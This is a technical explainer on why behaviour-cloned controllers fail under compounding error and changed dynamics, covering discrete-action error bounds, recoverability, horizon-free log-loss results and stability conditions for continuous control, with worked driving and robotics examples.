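# The brittleness of imitation learning under changed dynamics and over long tasks

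## Learning a policy from recorded expert actions

Imitation learning is a set of machine-learning methods that train a controller on recordings of an expert doing a task. The expert may be a person, such as a driver or robot-arm operator, or an existing program. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to show than to write down as rules, and have applied them to cars, drones, legged robots and robot arms. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a model directly to the expert's actions. A cloned controller can reproduce its recordings almost exactly and still fail when it runs by itself, because its small errors may lead it into situations missing from the recordings, or because the world may respond to its actions differently than it did to the expert's.

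### The terms, for a car in its lane

Keeping a car in its lane is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* x describes the situation at one moment: where the car sits in the lane, its heading, its speed. The *action* u is what the driver does about it, here a steering angle together with a setting for throttle and brake. A *policy* π is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The expert's policy has the symbol π* and the learner's copy the symbol π̂. The *dynamics* f are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state:

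x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The index t counts decisions. Everything between the steering wheel and the car's next position is part of f, including the tyres, the road surface and the weight of the luggage. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions in one run of the task, and the *cost* c(x, u) is a penalty for each step, such as the distance from the lane centre. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy in a driving simulator. The policy acts 20 times a second, so even a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200.

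Real controllers rarely have access to the full state, so they work from observations. Kieto's observations are a quarter of a second of camera images, laser-scanner readings and speed signals, plus a list of points along the lane ahead.

### Behaviour cloning, step by step

The first step is to record the expert. Kieto used the simulator's autopilot as the expert and collected 448 recordings, typically 30 seconds long, for a total of about 3.3 hours of driving. Each moment yields a pair: the observation, and the throttle, brake and steering that the autopilot chose. The second step is to choose the form of the model. In the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) advise using a model expressive enough to capture the expert's behaviour but no more complex than the data can support. Kieto used a neural network with 1.36 million parameters.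 A loss function then measures the gap between the predicted and recorded actions, for instance as the squared difference, and an optimisation routine adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the recordings is small.

Up to this point the procedure is ordinary supervised learning, like fitting a model to labelled photographs. But when the policy runs, the network receives an observation and outputs an action, the car moves, and the next observation depends on that action. Control engineers call this a *closed loop*; in an *open loop*, the actions are fixed in advance. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a policy in a closed loop breaks this assumption because it influences its later inputs.

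Cloning is popular partly because it needs neither a reward function nor trials, unlike *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Someone has to write the reward function, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit a badly written one in ways nobody wanted. The trials may also be expensive or dangerous. Cloning also needs no knowledge of the dynamics and takes little computation, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes. Demonstrations can convey things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Where a good simulator makes trials safe and inexpensive, though, Gammelli and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be the better choice.

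### Demonstration error and execution error

Two different quantities measure how well a learned policy copies the expert. E[ … | π, f ] denotes the average over runs in which policy π chooses the actions under dynamics f, and the sums run from t = 1 to H. The definitions below slightly simplify those in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025).

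Demonstration error = E[ Σ ‖π̂(x(t)) − π*(x(t))‖ | π*, f ]

Execution error = E[ Σ c(x(t), u(t)) | π̂, f ] − E[ Σ c(x(t), u(t)) | π*, f ]

The important policy is the one named after the bar. Demonstration error compares the learner's choices with the expert's in states the expert visited. The first term of execution error concerns states the learner reaches by its own actions, and the recordings may contain none of these states. Training lowers demonstration error but does not directly control this term.

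A small calculation makes the gap concrete. Let x be the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, and let each steering action shift the car sideways by u, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The expert removes half of any offset at each step, π*(x) = −x/2, but begins every recorded drive exactly in the centre and therefore stays there. All the recorded pairs read x = 0, u = 0. Now take two learners:

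- Learner A has the policy −x/2 + 0.001.
- Learner B has the policy x/10 + 0.001.

Both learners steer one millimetre wrong in each recorded state, so their demonstration errors are identical, totalling 5 centimetres over 50 steps. In the closed loop, learner A's offset settles at 2 millimetres. Learner B's offset grows by a tenth plus one millimetre at every step, leaving it about 1.16 metres off centre after 50 steps, or two and a half seconds at Kieto's rate of 20 decisions a second. No test on the recordings could distinguish the two learners, because the recordings contain no off-centre state in which their policies differ.

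How fast the gap can grow depends on the setting. Ross and Bagnell derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed continuous-control problems in which the gap grows exponentially even though the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out over time.

Working systems show the same gap, though not uniformly. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller trained by behaviour cloning that failed in flight despite nearly matching the expert on 5,000 held-out frames of expert flight. The median error of its first velocity command was 0.02 metres per second, and it selected the same type of manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of frames. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), which covers the control of a nuclear power plant, the imitation loss tracked the closed-loop cost closely across several network designs.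 Yet designs with similar losses differed by up to 6 points in feasibility, roughly the share of runs that keep within the plant's operating constraints. The average loss on recorded actions may therefore predict the average cost well but miss the occasional violations that an operator cares about most.

Kieto's policy drove a car for hours, alone on the road, without a collision. Its mean steering error on expert states was about 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1, though Kieto notes that this figure does not by itself show that the policy can drive. Each recording began with the car displaced at random by up to a quarter of a metre sideways and 3 degrees in heading, so the autopilot had to show some corrections. This may have helped the policy, but the runs were not a controlled test. In the calculation above, a handful of displaced starts would have exposed learner B. *Physical AI* makes the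 general point that success in the closed loop depends on coverage, meaning whether the demonstrations include the states that the policy will meet.

### Compounding error and dynamics change

Learner B fails on the same road and with the same tyres as the expert, so the dynamics have not changed. Its own steering takes it into unfamiliar states. In this failure, called *compounding error*, execution error grows beyond demonstration error because early mistakes lead to states where later mistakes are more likely or more serious. A learner that copied the expert perfectly, with π̂ = π* everywhere, would have an execution error of zero.

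A perfect copy gives no such protection against a *dynamics change*, a difference between the dynamics f during the demonstrations and the dynamics g in use. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) give the example of a car that has learned only from dry, sunny roads and then has to drive in a blizzard. Suppose the expert, driving at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour), starts to brake 20 metres before a stop line. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 14 metres to stop. On ice, where they slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 98 metres. A flawless copy of the expert's rule brakes at the same point as before and slides across the line, because the rule is wrong for the new road.

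With J(π, f) for the expected total cost of policy π under dynamics f, simple algebra separates the two contributions:

J(π̂, g) − J(π*, f) = [ J(π̂, g) − J(π*, g) ] + [ J(π*, g) − J(π*, f) ]

Copying the expert more accurately can shrink only J(π̂, g) − J(π*, g). The remainder, J(π*, g) − J(π*, f), is how much worse the expert's old rule performs in the new conditions. Some of that decline may be unavoidable, since ice makes driving harder for anyone.

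Changed dynamics make even copying the expert harder. Goel and colleagues keep the expert's policy the same in both environments and score the learner against it in the new one. They show that unlimited recordings from the old environment may not help, because the new dynamics can lead the expert through entirely different states, and the old data does not determine what the expert would do there. A change in dynamics can therefore do harm in two ways, by making the expert's policy inappropriate and by leading to states that the recordings do not cover. A difference between the states seen in training and those met in use is usually called *covariate shift*. Compounding error and changed dynamics can both produce it, so its presence does not identify the cause.

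*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) observes that plain cloning and several related methods assume identical dynamics in training and in use. Violating this assumption is sometimes harmless. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) recorded demonstrations on two standard simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a swimmer, and ran the cloned policies on six altered versions that were heavier, lighter or differently proportioned. The policies performed reasonably on four of the six, but failed to move about at all on the heavy ant and the ant with altered limbs. *Learning from Observation* (2025) points out that if the learner's motors have different torque limits or friction from the expert's, there may be no action that produces the expert's next state.

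In practice, the two failures often occur together. Suppose a gust pushes a drone that learned in calm air off the recorded path. The changed dynamics caused the displacement, but the policy must now act in a state that the expert never showed, and an error there moves the drone further away. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, address both problems in a simulated drone, calling them policy-induced and uncertainty-induced distribution shift. To reduce the drone's own errors, they train the policy to match the derivatives of the expert's policy as well as its actions. (In the lane example, the derivative is what distinguishes learner A, at −1/2, from learner B, at +1/10.) This training optimises performance only for the nominal system on which the expert flew and doesn't correct for changed dynamics, so they add an adaptive controller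 that counteracts disturbances during flight.

### Overfitting and poor experts

Both failures differ from *overfitting*, in which a model matches its training recordings closely but does badly on fresh recordings from the same source. Testing on held-out recordings reveals overfitting, and more data usually reduces it. Learner B would pass every such test, because fresh drives by the same expert would again show only x = 0.

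*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) provides experimental support, using simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted experts that move in a human-like way. On two tasks, the loss on held-out data kept rising during training, the standard sign of overfitting, but the success rate generally did not fall and ended well above its level at the point of lowest held-out loss. Park and Levine also trained policies on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, which rules out both overfitting and a shortage of data. Policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely on the two tasks tested. Policies that used *action chunking*, here predicting 25 actions at once and carrying them out before observing again, did far better. Park and Levine do not claim to have found the reason. Their candidate explanations include compounding error and the expert's actions depending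 on history that the current state omits.

Cloning can also fail because the expert performs poorly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, but people do not. When human examples are noisy or mistaken, the standard loss trains the robot to reproduce the mistakes, a problem that *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) aims to correct. Execution error, as defined above, does not measure this problem because it compares the policy only with the expert, so a policy that exactly copies a bad driver has zero error.

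### Inferring the expert's goal instead

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare this with cloning using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. The inverse method might instead infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets outside the recordings. The researchers add that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a learner with different dynamics, which is a reason to infer the expert's goal and not just copy the actions.

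Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so inferring a reward requires some further principle to choose among them. Training a policy for the inferred reward also requires a model of the dynamics or a way to practise under them. A policy trained on a reward for stopping before the line would learn to brake earlier on ice only if its training included ice.

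## How errors accumulate when actions are discrete

Actions are discrete when a policy chooses from a finite list, such as the buttons on a game controller. At each step the learner picks either the expert's action or a different one, so its mistakes are easy to count. Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound is based on such a count.

### The quadratic bound, line by line

Let ε(t) be the probability that the learner and the expert would choose different actions at step t, in a state that the expert reached by its own actions. The average of ε(1), …, ε(H) is ε, the demonstration error per step. The bound has four premises:

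- The expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step.
- Every step costs between 0 and 1.
- The learner starts from the same states as the expert and acts under the same dynamics.
- ε is the true error rate over all the runs the expert might produce, and not just the rate on the recordings.

The premises do not restrict what the learner does in states the expert never reaches. Since the dynamics stay fixed, J(π) can stand for the expected total cost J(π, f). The bound then follows in five steps.

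1. Run the expert and the learner side by side, with the same starting state and the same chance events. As long as their actions agree, they are in the same state and pay the same costs.
2. Suppose their actions first differ at step t. The learner is then still in a state from the expert's run, so the probability of a first difference at step t is at most ε(t).
3. Counting step t itself, H − t + 1 steps remain. On each of them the learner pays at most 1 more than the expert.
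4. Multiplying and adding over all steps gives J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ Σ ε(t) (H − t + 1).
5. H − t + 1 is never more than H, and the ε(t) add up to Hε. The extra cost is therefore at most H × Hε = H²ε.

One factor of H comes from the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. If errors are equally likely at every step, the sum in line 4 is at most εH(H + 1)/2, or about half of H²ε. The extra cost also cannot exceed H, because mistakes can spoil at most H steps in a run.

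Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach the bound, citing one in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εH) J(π*) + H²ε. A robot at a fork in the road fits this formula. The left branch costs nothing, while the right branch leads into a pit that the robot cannot leave and costs 1 at every step. The expert always goes left. Suppose the learner goes right with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. Over 100 steps, its average error rate is only 0.001, but its expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is exactly H²ε.

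Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. In training, the program receives the correct previous symbol as input, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a sequence with only two possible symbols, in which one slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip cancels the first. With ε = 0.01 and 100 symbols, the program makes about 29 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if it always received the correct previous symbol.

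### One per cent error over a hundred steps

Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.01 at every step, independently of what happened before. Its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The cost of an error depends on what follows it. If each error costs one step, the expected extra cost is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the first error spoils every step from then on, step t is still intact with probability 0.99^t, so the expected extra cost is

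100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^100) ≈ 37.

(This number matches the 37% only because ε times H happens to equal 1.) The table shows the calculation for shorter and longer tasks with the same error rate.

| Horizon H | Chance of no error | Extra cost if each error costs one step | Extra cost if the first error spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

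Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss in the last column by about 70, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 24, because at that length the learner loses most of the run. To keep the expected loss on a 100-step task to one step, a learner that can never recover may err only about once in 5,000 decisions, compared with once in 100 for a learner that loses one step per error.

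### Recoverability

Recoverability describes where a task lies between these two cases. Let Q(x, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state x and then letting the expert finish the run. The recoverability parameter μ is the largest possible value of

Q(x, a) − Q(x, π*(x))

over all states, actions and steps. It is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. At the fork, μ equals H, since even the expert cannot leave the pit. In the lane example the expert halves any offset at each step. If the cost is the distance from the centre in metres, a single wrong move of one metre costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2 however long the drive.

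Let ε̂ be the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ μHε̂.

The proof compares a series of mixed runs, in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert finishes. The expert takes every action when k = 0, and the learner does when k = H. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner reached, and the expert completes the run either way. This adds at most μ to the total cost if the two would choose different actions, and nothing otherwise. Summing the H changes bounds the learner's extra cost by μHε̂. For H = 100 and ε̂ = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1 when μ = 1 and at most 5 when μ = 5. The bound grows linearly with H as long as μ stays the same for longer tasks.

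Cloning, however, reduces ε, not ε̂. After one mistake a cloned policy may be wrong at every later step, so ε̂ can be as large as Hε, which makes the bound μHε̂ quadratic in H again. Learner B in the lane example drifted away because it had never learned to correct an offset, even though its expert could correct any. Recoverability therefore gives linear growth only if the learner makes few errors in the states it reaches itself. Methods such as DAgger aim to reduce those errors by having the expert label these states during training.

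Ross and colleagues describe two cases in which μ stays small. In one, the cost counts disagreements with the expert, so μ is at most 1. In the other, the expert needs only a few steps to return to the kind of states it would have visited. The value of μ also depends on the dynamics, since an expert may be able to correct a steering error on a dry road but not on ice.

### How far recordings alone can go

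The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked how closely a learner can match the expert's performance when it has N recordings. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and allowed the expert to follow a different rule at each step.

With a deterministic expert, the cloned policy copies the recorded action wherever it has one and guesses elsewhere, so all its errors come from states that the recordings miss. If the expert visits a state with probability p at a given step, N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This product never exceeds 1/N. It is largest when p is about 1/N, because such a state is rare enough to be missing from the recordings but common enough to come up in use. Summed over all |S| states, the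 expected error is at most |S|/N. Substituting this for ε in the quadratic bound gives a performance gap of order |S|H²/N, so a task twice as long needs four times as many recordings to keep the same bound.

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learning method can improve on this rate in every task. In their hardest tasks, each state has one correct action, and every other action leads to a trap where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the run. They choose the probabilities of the states so that any learner will err at a rate of at least order |S|/N. Letting the learner act and question the expert for N runs does not help, because once it departs from the expert's action, it is trapped and learns nothing more of use in that run. It does best to follow the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary recording.

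The robot at the fork is a weaker example because its error rate was assumed, and one recording would be enough to teach a cloned policy to go left. Rajaraman and colleagues make the same point about Ross and Bagnell's own example, which cloning solves from a single recording. That example proves that the inequality between ε and the extra cost cannot be tightened, but not that cloning will produce a learner whose extra cost reaches that limit.

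Knowing the dynamics helps. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a method that copies the expert in every state that appears in one half of the recordings. In the remaining states, it picks actions so that its predicted runs visit states and take actions about as often as the other half of the recordings do. Its performance falls short of the expert's by at most order |S|H^(3/2)/N, which grows more slowly than H². An approximate model of the dynamics also works but adds an error. Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, no method can keep the shortfall below |S|H/N in every task.

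### Counting failed runs instead of failed steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the view that a cloned policy's error normally grows quadratically with task length. The paper analyses cloning with the *log-loss*, a standard training objective that is also used for next-token prediction in language models. For each recorded step, the loss is −log π(a | x), where π(a | x) is the probability the policy gives the expert's action. Adding these losses over a recording is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and taking the negative log, so training looks for the policy that makes the complete recordings most likely.

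Let Π be the *policy class*, the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| the number of policies in it. Let R be the range of the total cost of a run. For a deterministic expert and n recordings, the theorem sets an upper limit on the extra cost:

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The probability that the recordings lead to a policy above this limit is at most δ, which can be chosen freely. The theorem requires a *well-specified* policy class, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy. The horizon H does not appear in the formula, but the bound is independent of it only if neither R nor log |Π| grows with H. Log |Π| stays constant when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks almost always do in practice. R stays constant if the task has a single reward at the end, or if the total reward is divided by the length of the run. If each step can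 add up to 1 to the total, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H.

The proof considers ρ, the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's at least once in a run.

1. A run with no disagreement has no extra cost, and any other run has an extra cost of at most R. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Rρ.
2. ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both follow the same path up to the first disagreement. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate it.
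3. The log-loss limits ρ. The researchers use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and apply it to the distributions of complete runs. ρ is at most four times this distance, and the distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The second step removes the usual difficulty of moving from the expert's states to the learner's.

A simpler case shows why the result does not depend on the horizon. Suppose every policy in the class is deterministic and training picks one that matches all the recordings exactly. A policy that departs from the expert in a share ρ of runs matches n independent recordings with probability (1 − ρ)^n. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, the chance that any policy with ρ above 1.7% matches every recording is under 5%. The calculation is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000.

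This is consistent with the quadratic bound. The chance of at least one error in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so ρ ≤ Hε. When R = H, the limit Rρ then becomes H²ε. But Hε may greatly overstate a trained policy's chance of making an error, since training on long recordings is likely to reject a policy with a constant error rate per step. Such a policy has more chances to err on a longer task, which also makes training on full recordings of that task more likely to reject it. The learner that errs independently at 1% of steps has a ρ of 63% over 100 steps, and its chance of reproducing ten recordings of that length in full is only 0.004%.

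The result also agrees with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. They let the expert follow a separate rule at each step, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H, and the error again grows quadratically with H.

Experts who sometimes choose at random are harder to copy. Foster and colleagues show that the learner's extra loss relative to such an expert generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, instead of 1/n. If each step can incur a loss of up to 1, the number of recordings needed for a fixed accuracy grows with H² in the worst case, even when the policy class is well specified and shares its parameters across steps. The requirement becomes linear in H under a two-sided version of recoverability, in which no single action can change the expert's expected result by more than a constant, for better or worse.

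### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks, scaling the rewards so that the expert's average total did not depend on the length of a run. They varied that length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and from 50 to 300 in Beamrider, an Atari game in which the learner shoots enemies. With the number of recordings held fixed, longer runs did not noticeably increase the learner's shortfall against the expert in either task. In Beamrider the shortfall fell slightly, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data.

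The other two tasks had horizons of 10 to 40 steps. One was to steer a car around obstacles on a grid, and the other was to complete a string of brackets so that every opening bracket was closed. Longer horizons made the results slightly worse for the car and clearly worse for the brackets. The researchers attribute this to the expert's policy becoming harder to represent as the task gets longer. To check, they roughly estimated its complexity from the size of the expert network's weights. The estimate rose with the horizon, more steeply for the brackets than for the car, which is indirect evidence for their explanation.

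The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert's policy and the theorem's main premise held in every experiment. The experiments provide little evidence that the log-loss itself made the difference, because squared error did about as well on Walker2d and the car task. However, squared error was a poorer guide to a policy's quality. In one Walker2d training run with that loss, policies with almost the same loss on held-out recordings earned quite different rewards, while the Hellinger distance between complete runs still predicted the reward well.

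The good results on Walker2d, which has continuous actions, do not extend to continuous control in general, where Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors can grow exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the log-loss guarantee does not carry over because it requires the learned distribution of actions to be close to the expert's in a sense that is not achievable with continuous actions, even for deterministic policies.

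### When access to the expert helps

If cloning can avoid quadratic growth, there is less reason to question the expert during training. Foster and colleagues construct a family of tasks with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Every mistake is recoverable, with μ = 1, and the learner knows the dynamics. Even so, on some task in the family, any method's expected performance is worse than the expert's by at least order H/n, whether or not it can question the expert. Log-loss cloning achieves this rate, so no interactive method can improve on it across all well-specified policy classes.

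Particular classes can still benefit. When the policy has separate parameters for each step, an interactive method can replace R in the bound with the recoverability parameter μ, which may be far smaller. The researchers also construct three kinds of task in which access to the expert saves an arbitrarily large amount of data:

- The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the action that corrects a wrong first move is simple. An offline learner has to copy the complicated pattern. An interactive learner can get the first step wrong and learn the correction instead.
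- The expert also reports how good each available action is. This can make a complicated expert much easier to learn from, but only if the learner receives the reports in states that it has reached itself.
- One state reveals which of the candidate policies the expert is using, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits the state can identify the expert almost at once. DAgger gains nothing here because it does not explore deliberately.

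Foster and colleagues call the first and third of these constructions somewhat contrived. They also expect interaction to help in practice for reasons their theory does not cover. One possible reason is that the policy class does not contain the expert.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

A policy class can lack the expert's policy because the network is too small, the expert sees something that the learner's sensors do not register, or the expert relies on memory that the learner doesn't have. Suppose a signal invisible to the learner changes the correct action at 1% of steps, independently each time. Every policy in the class will then get those steps wrong or make at least as many mistakes elsewhere, and more recordings cannot remove these errors. The learner with a constant 1% error rate, which training would reject if the class contained the expert's policy, is now the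 best available.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) followed up the log-loss result for such cases in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They prove that if the best policy in the class is at a squared Hellinger distance d from the expert, measured over complete runs, log-loss training can produce a policy whose distance is of order dH. In the extreme case, training may learn nothing useful even though a good policy exists. If that good policy assigns zero probability to a single recorded action, its log-loss is infinite and training rejects it, however good it is otherwise. The error can also grow with H even when none of the probabilities are close to zero.

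Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a different method could avoid the factor of H. The recordings contain enough information to keep the factor constant, but the only known general method for doing so requires an impractical optimisation. Any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step, including the losses used in interactive imitation, has a worst-case factor of at least order H. They also prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better for one simple family of models. When there are only two actions, extra computation can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any fixed number K.

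Foster and colleagues prove that log-loss cloning keeps its horizon-free guarantee under a stricter condition, which is that some policy in the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence. This divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small. They also find that incomplete training does less harm with log-loss than with a count of wrong actions. A training error of ε_opt adds a term of order Rε_opt to the performance gap with log-loss, compared with RHε_opt for the count. However, the log-loss error is a total for the whole recording, while the count is an average per step, so the advantage of log-loss is smaller than these terms suggest. If the log-loss error is the same at every step, the total grows in proportion to H and the factor of H returns.

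Experiments also point to misspecification as a cause. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies that see only part of the state to imitate experts. Even after adjusting for how well each policy predicted the expert's actions, the shortfall of the cloned policies depended strongly on the horizon. The dependence was weaker with DAgger, probably because the tasks allowed recovery. Since Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks with a well-specified policy class, the researchers suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data. This compares two separate sets of experiments, so other differences may have contributed. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies how interactive methods can learn efficiently despite misspecification and which states their practice runs should start from.

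### Errors on rare states

A learner with a small ε can still be unreliable in rare states, because ε weights each state by how often the expert visits it. Imagine a 100-step task in which one run in 1,000 begins in an unusual state, and the learner always gets the first action wrong there. This mistake adds only 0.00001 to ε. If it spoils the whole run, one run in 1,000 fails completely, but the average cost rises by only 0.1, in line with the quadratic bound. A safety test on 100 fresh recordings would probably miss the problem, since there is only about a 10% chance that any of them contains the unusual state.

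The bound also assumes that the rare state stays rare. If the same learner is deployed where one run in ten begins in that state, its average extra cost rises from 0.1 to 10, even though its ε on the original expert's runs is still 0.00001. A change in dynamics can also raise the cost by pushing the learner into such a state mid-run. The log-loss guarantee has the same limitation, because ρ is also an average over runs with the original starting states and dynamics.

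## How errors accumulate when actions are continuous

A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value within a range, so a learner that predicts one will nearly always be slightly wrong. The outcome depends on the size of each error and whether the system shrinks or enlarges it afterwards.

### Why counting mistakes no longer works

The bounds for discrete actions start from the error rate ε, the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. When actions are continuous, ε is usually 1, because the learner almost never matches the expert exactly. Suppose the expert's action depends on a single number z between 0 and 1, and never changes faster than z does. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner given n exact examples at random values of z can reduce its typical error to about 1/n. But for every learning method and every n, there are experts whose action the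 learner has no chance of matching exactly at a new value of z, so ε stays at 1 even when the typical error is small.

The proof builds the expert's function by adding cosine waves with random weights, using more waves than there are examples. Since n examples fix only n combinations of the weights, the rest can still vary continuously. The expert's action at a new z could therefore be any number in some range, and a single guess has zero probability of matching it exactly.

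A thousand examples may reduce the typical error to 0.001 but leave ε at 1. The quadratic bound then equals H², far above the largest possible loss in a run. The Hellinger distance used in the log-loss guarantee is also at its maximum.

The discrete proofs rely on the learner and the expert being in exactly the same state for as long as they agree. Counting an action as correct if it is within, say, a millimetre of the expert's doesn't meet this requirement, because a one-millimetre difference puts them in different states, and the dynamics then determine how that gap changes. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, give the general bound: if one step can multiply a gap by up to G, then H steps can multiply it by up to G^H. Avoiding this exponential growth requires an assumption about stability.

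### Incremental stability

Take two runs of the same system, with states x(t) and x′(t) and actions u(t) and u′(t). The system has *exponential incremental input-to-state stability* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two runs,

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to t. In words, the effect of a different starting point fades exponentially, and so does the effect of each different action. With ρ = 0.9, about 35% of an effect remains after 10 steps and 0.003% after 100. The word "incremental" refers to the comparison between two runs.

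A system is stable in the open loop if the inequality in the definition holds for the dynamics f alone, with fixed sequences of actions. It is stable in the closed loop with a policy π if the inequality holds when π acts at every step and u(t) is a disturbance added to its action. The car in the lane example follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). It is not stable in the open loop, because an offset remains forever if nobody steers. When the expert steers, the offset follows x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + u(t), which satisfies the definition with C = 1 and ρ = 1/2.

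*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* describes incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. If the closed-loop system is stable in this sense under the expert's control, the expert can recover from any bounded disturbance.

### When errors stay in proportion

Suppose the learned policy itself makes the closed loop stable, with constants C and ρ. Let L be the most that its action can change per unit change in the state, and suppose the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit change in state or action. Simchowitz and colleagues then prove that

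execution error ≤ (2 + L) × C/(1 − ρ) × demonstration error.

The proof has three steps.

1. Change one action by an amount δ and let the learner finish the run. The later states shift by at most Cδ, Cρδ, Cρ²δ and so on, which add up to at most Cδ/(1 − ρ).
2. The learner's later actions shift by at most L times as much as the states. Adding the cost of the changed action itself, the whole run costs at most (2 + L)Cδ/(1 − ρ) more.
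3. Compare a series of mixed runs, in which the expert acts for the first k steps and the learner finishes. Changing k by one replaces a single action, in a state that the expert reached. The size of the replacement is the learner's error in that state, and adding up all H replacements gives the bound.

In the recoverability proof for discrete actions, the expert finishes the runs, so the learner must have a low error rate in the states it visits itself. Here the learned policy finishes them, and the relevant errors are those in the expert's states. Training reduces these errors, but the learned policy must also be stable.

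Learner A in the lane example meets this condition with C = 1, ρ = 1/2 and L = 1/2, so the multiplier is 5. Its demonstration error over 50 steps is 5 centimetres, so the bound on its summed distance from the lane centre is 25 centimetres. The actual sum is about 10 centimetres. Learner B multiplies any offset by 1.1 at each step, so no ρ below 1 satisfies the condition, and its summed distance is about 11 metres.

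Tu and colleagues worked out how many recordings a stable learner needs. Their measure of stability has a parameter a, which equals 1 when nearby runs converge exponentially fast and is larger when they converge more slowly. If training also forces the learned policy to be as stable as the expert, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy grows with the horizon H as H^(2a − 2/a). The number does not depend on H when a = 1, and it grows as H³ when a = 2.

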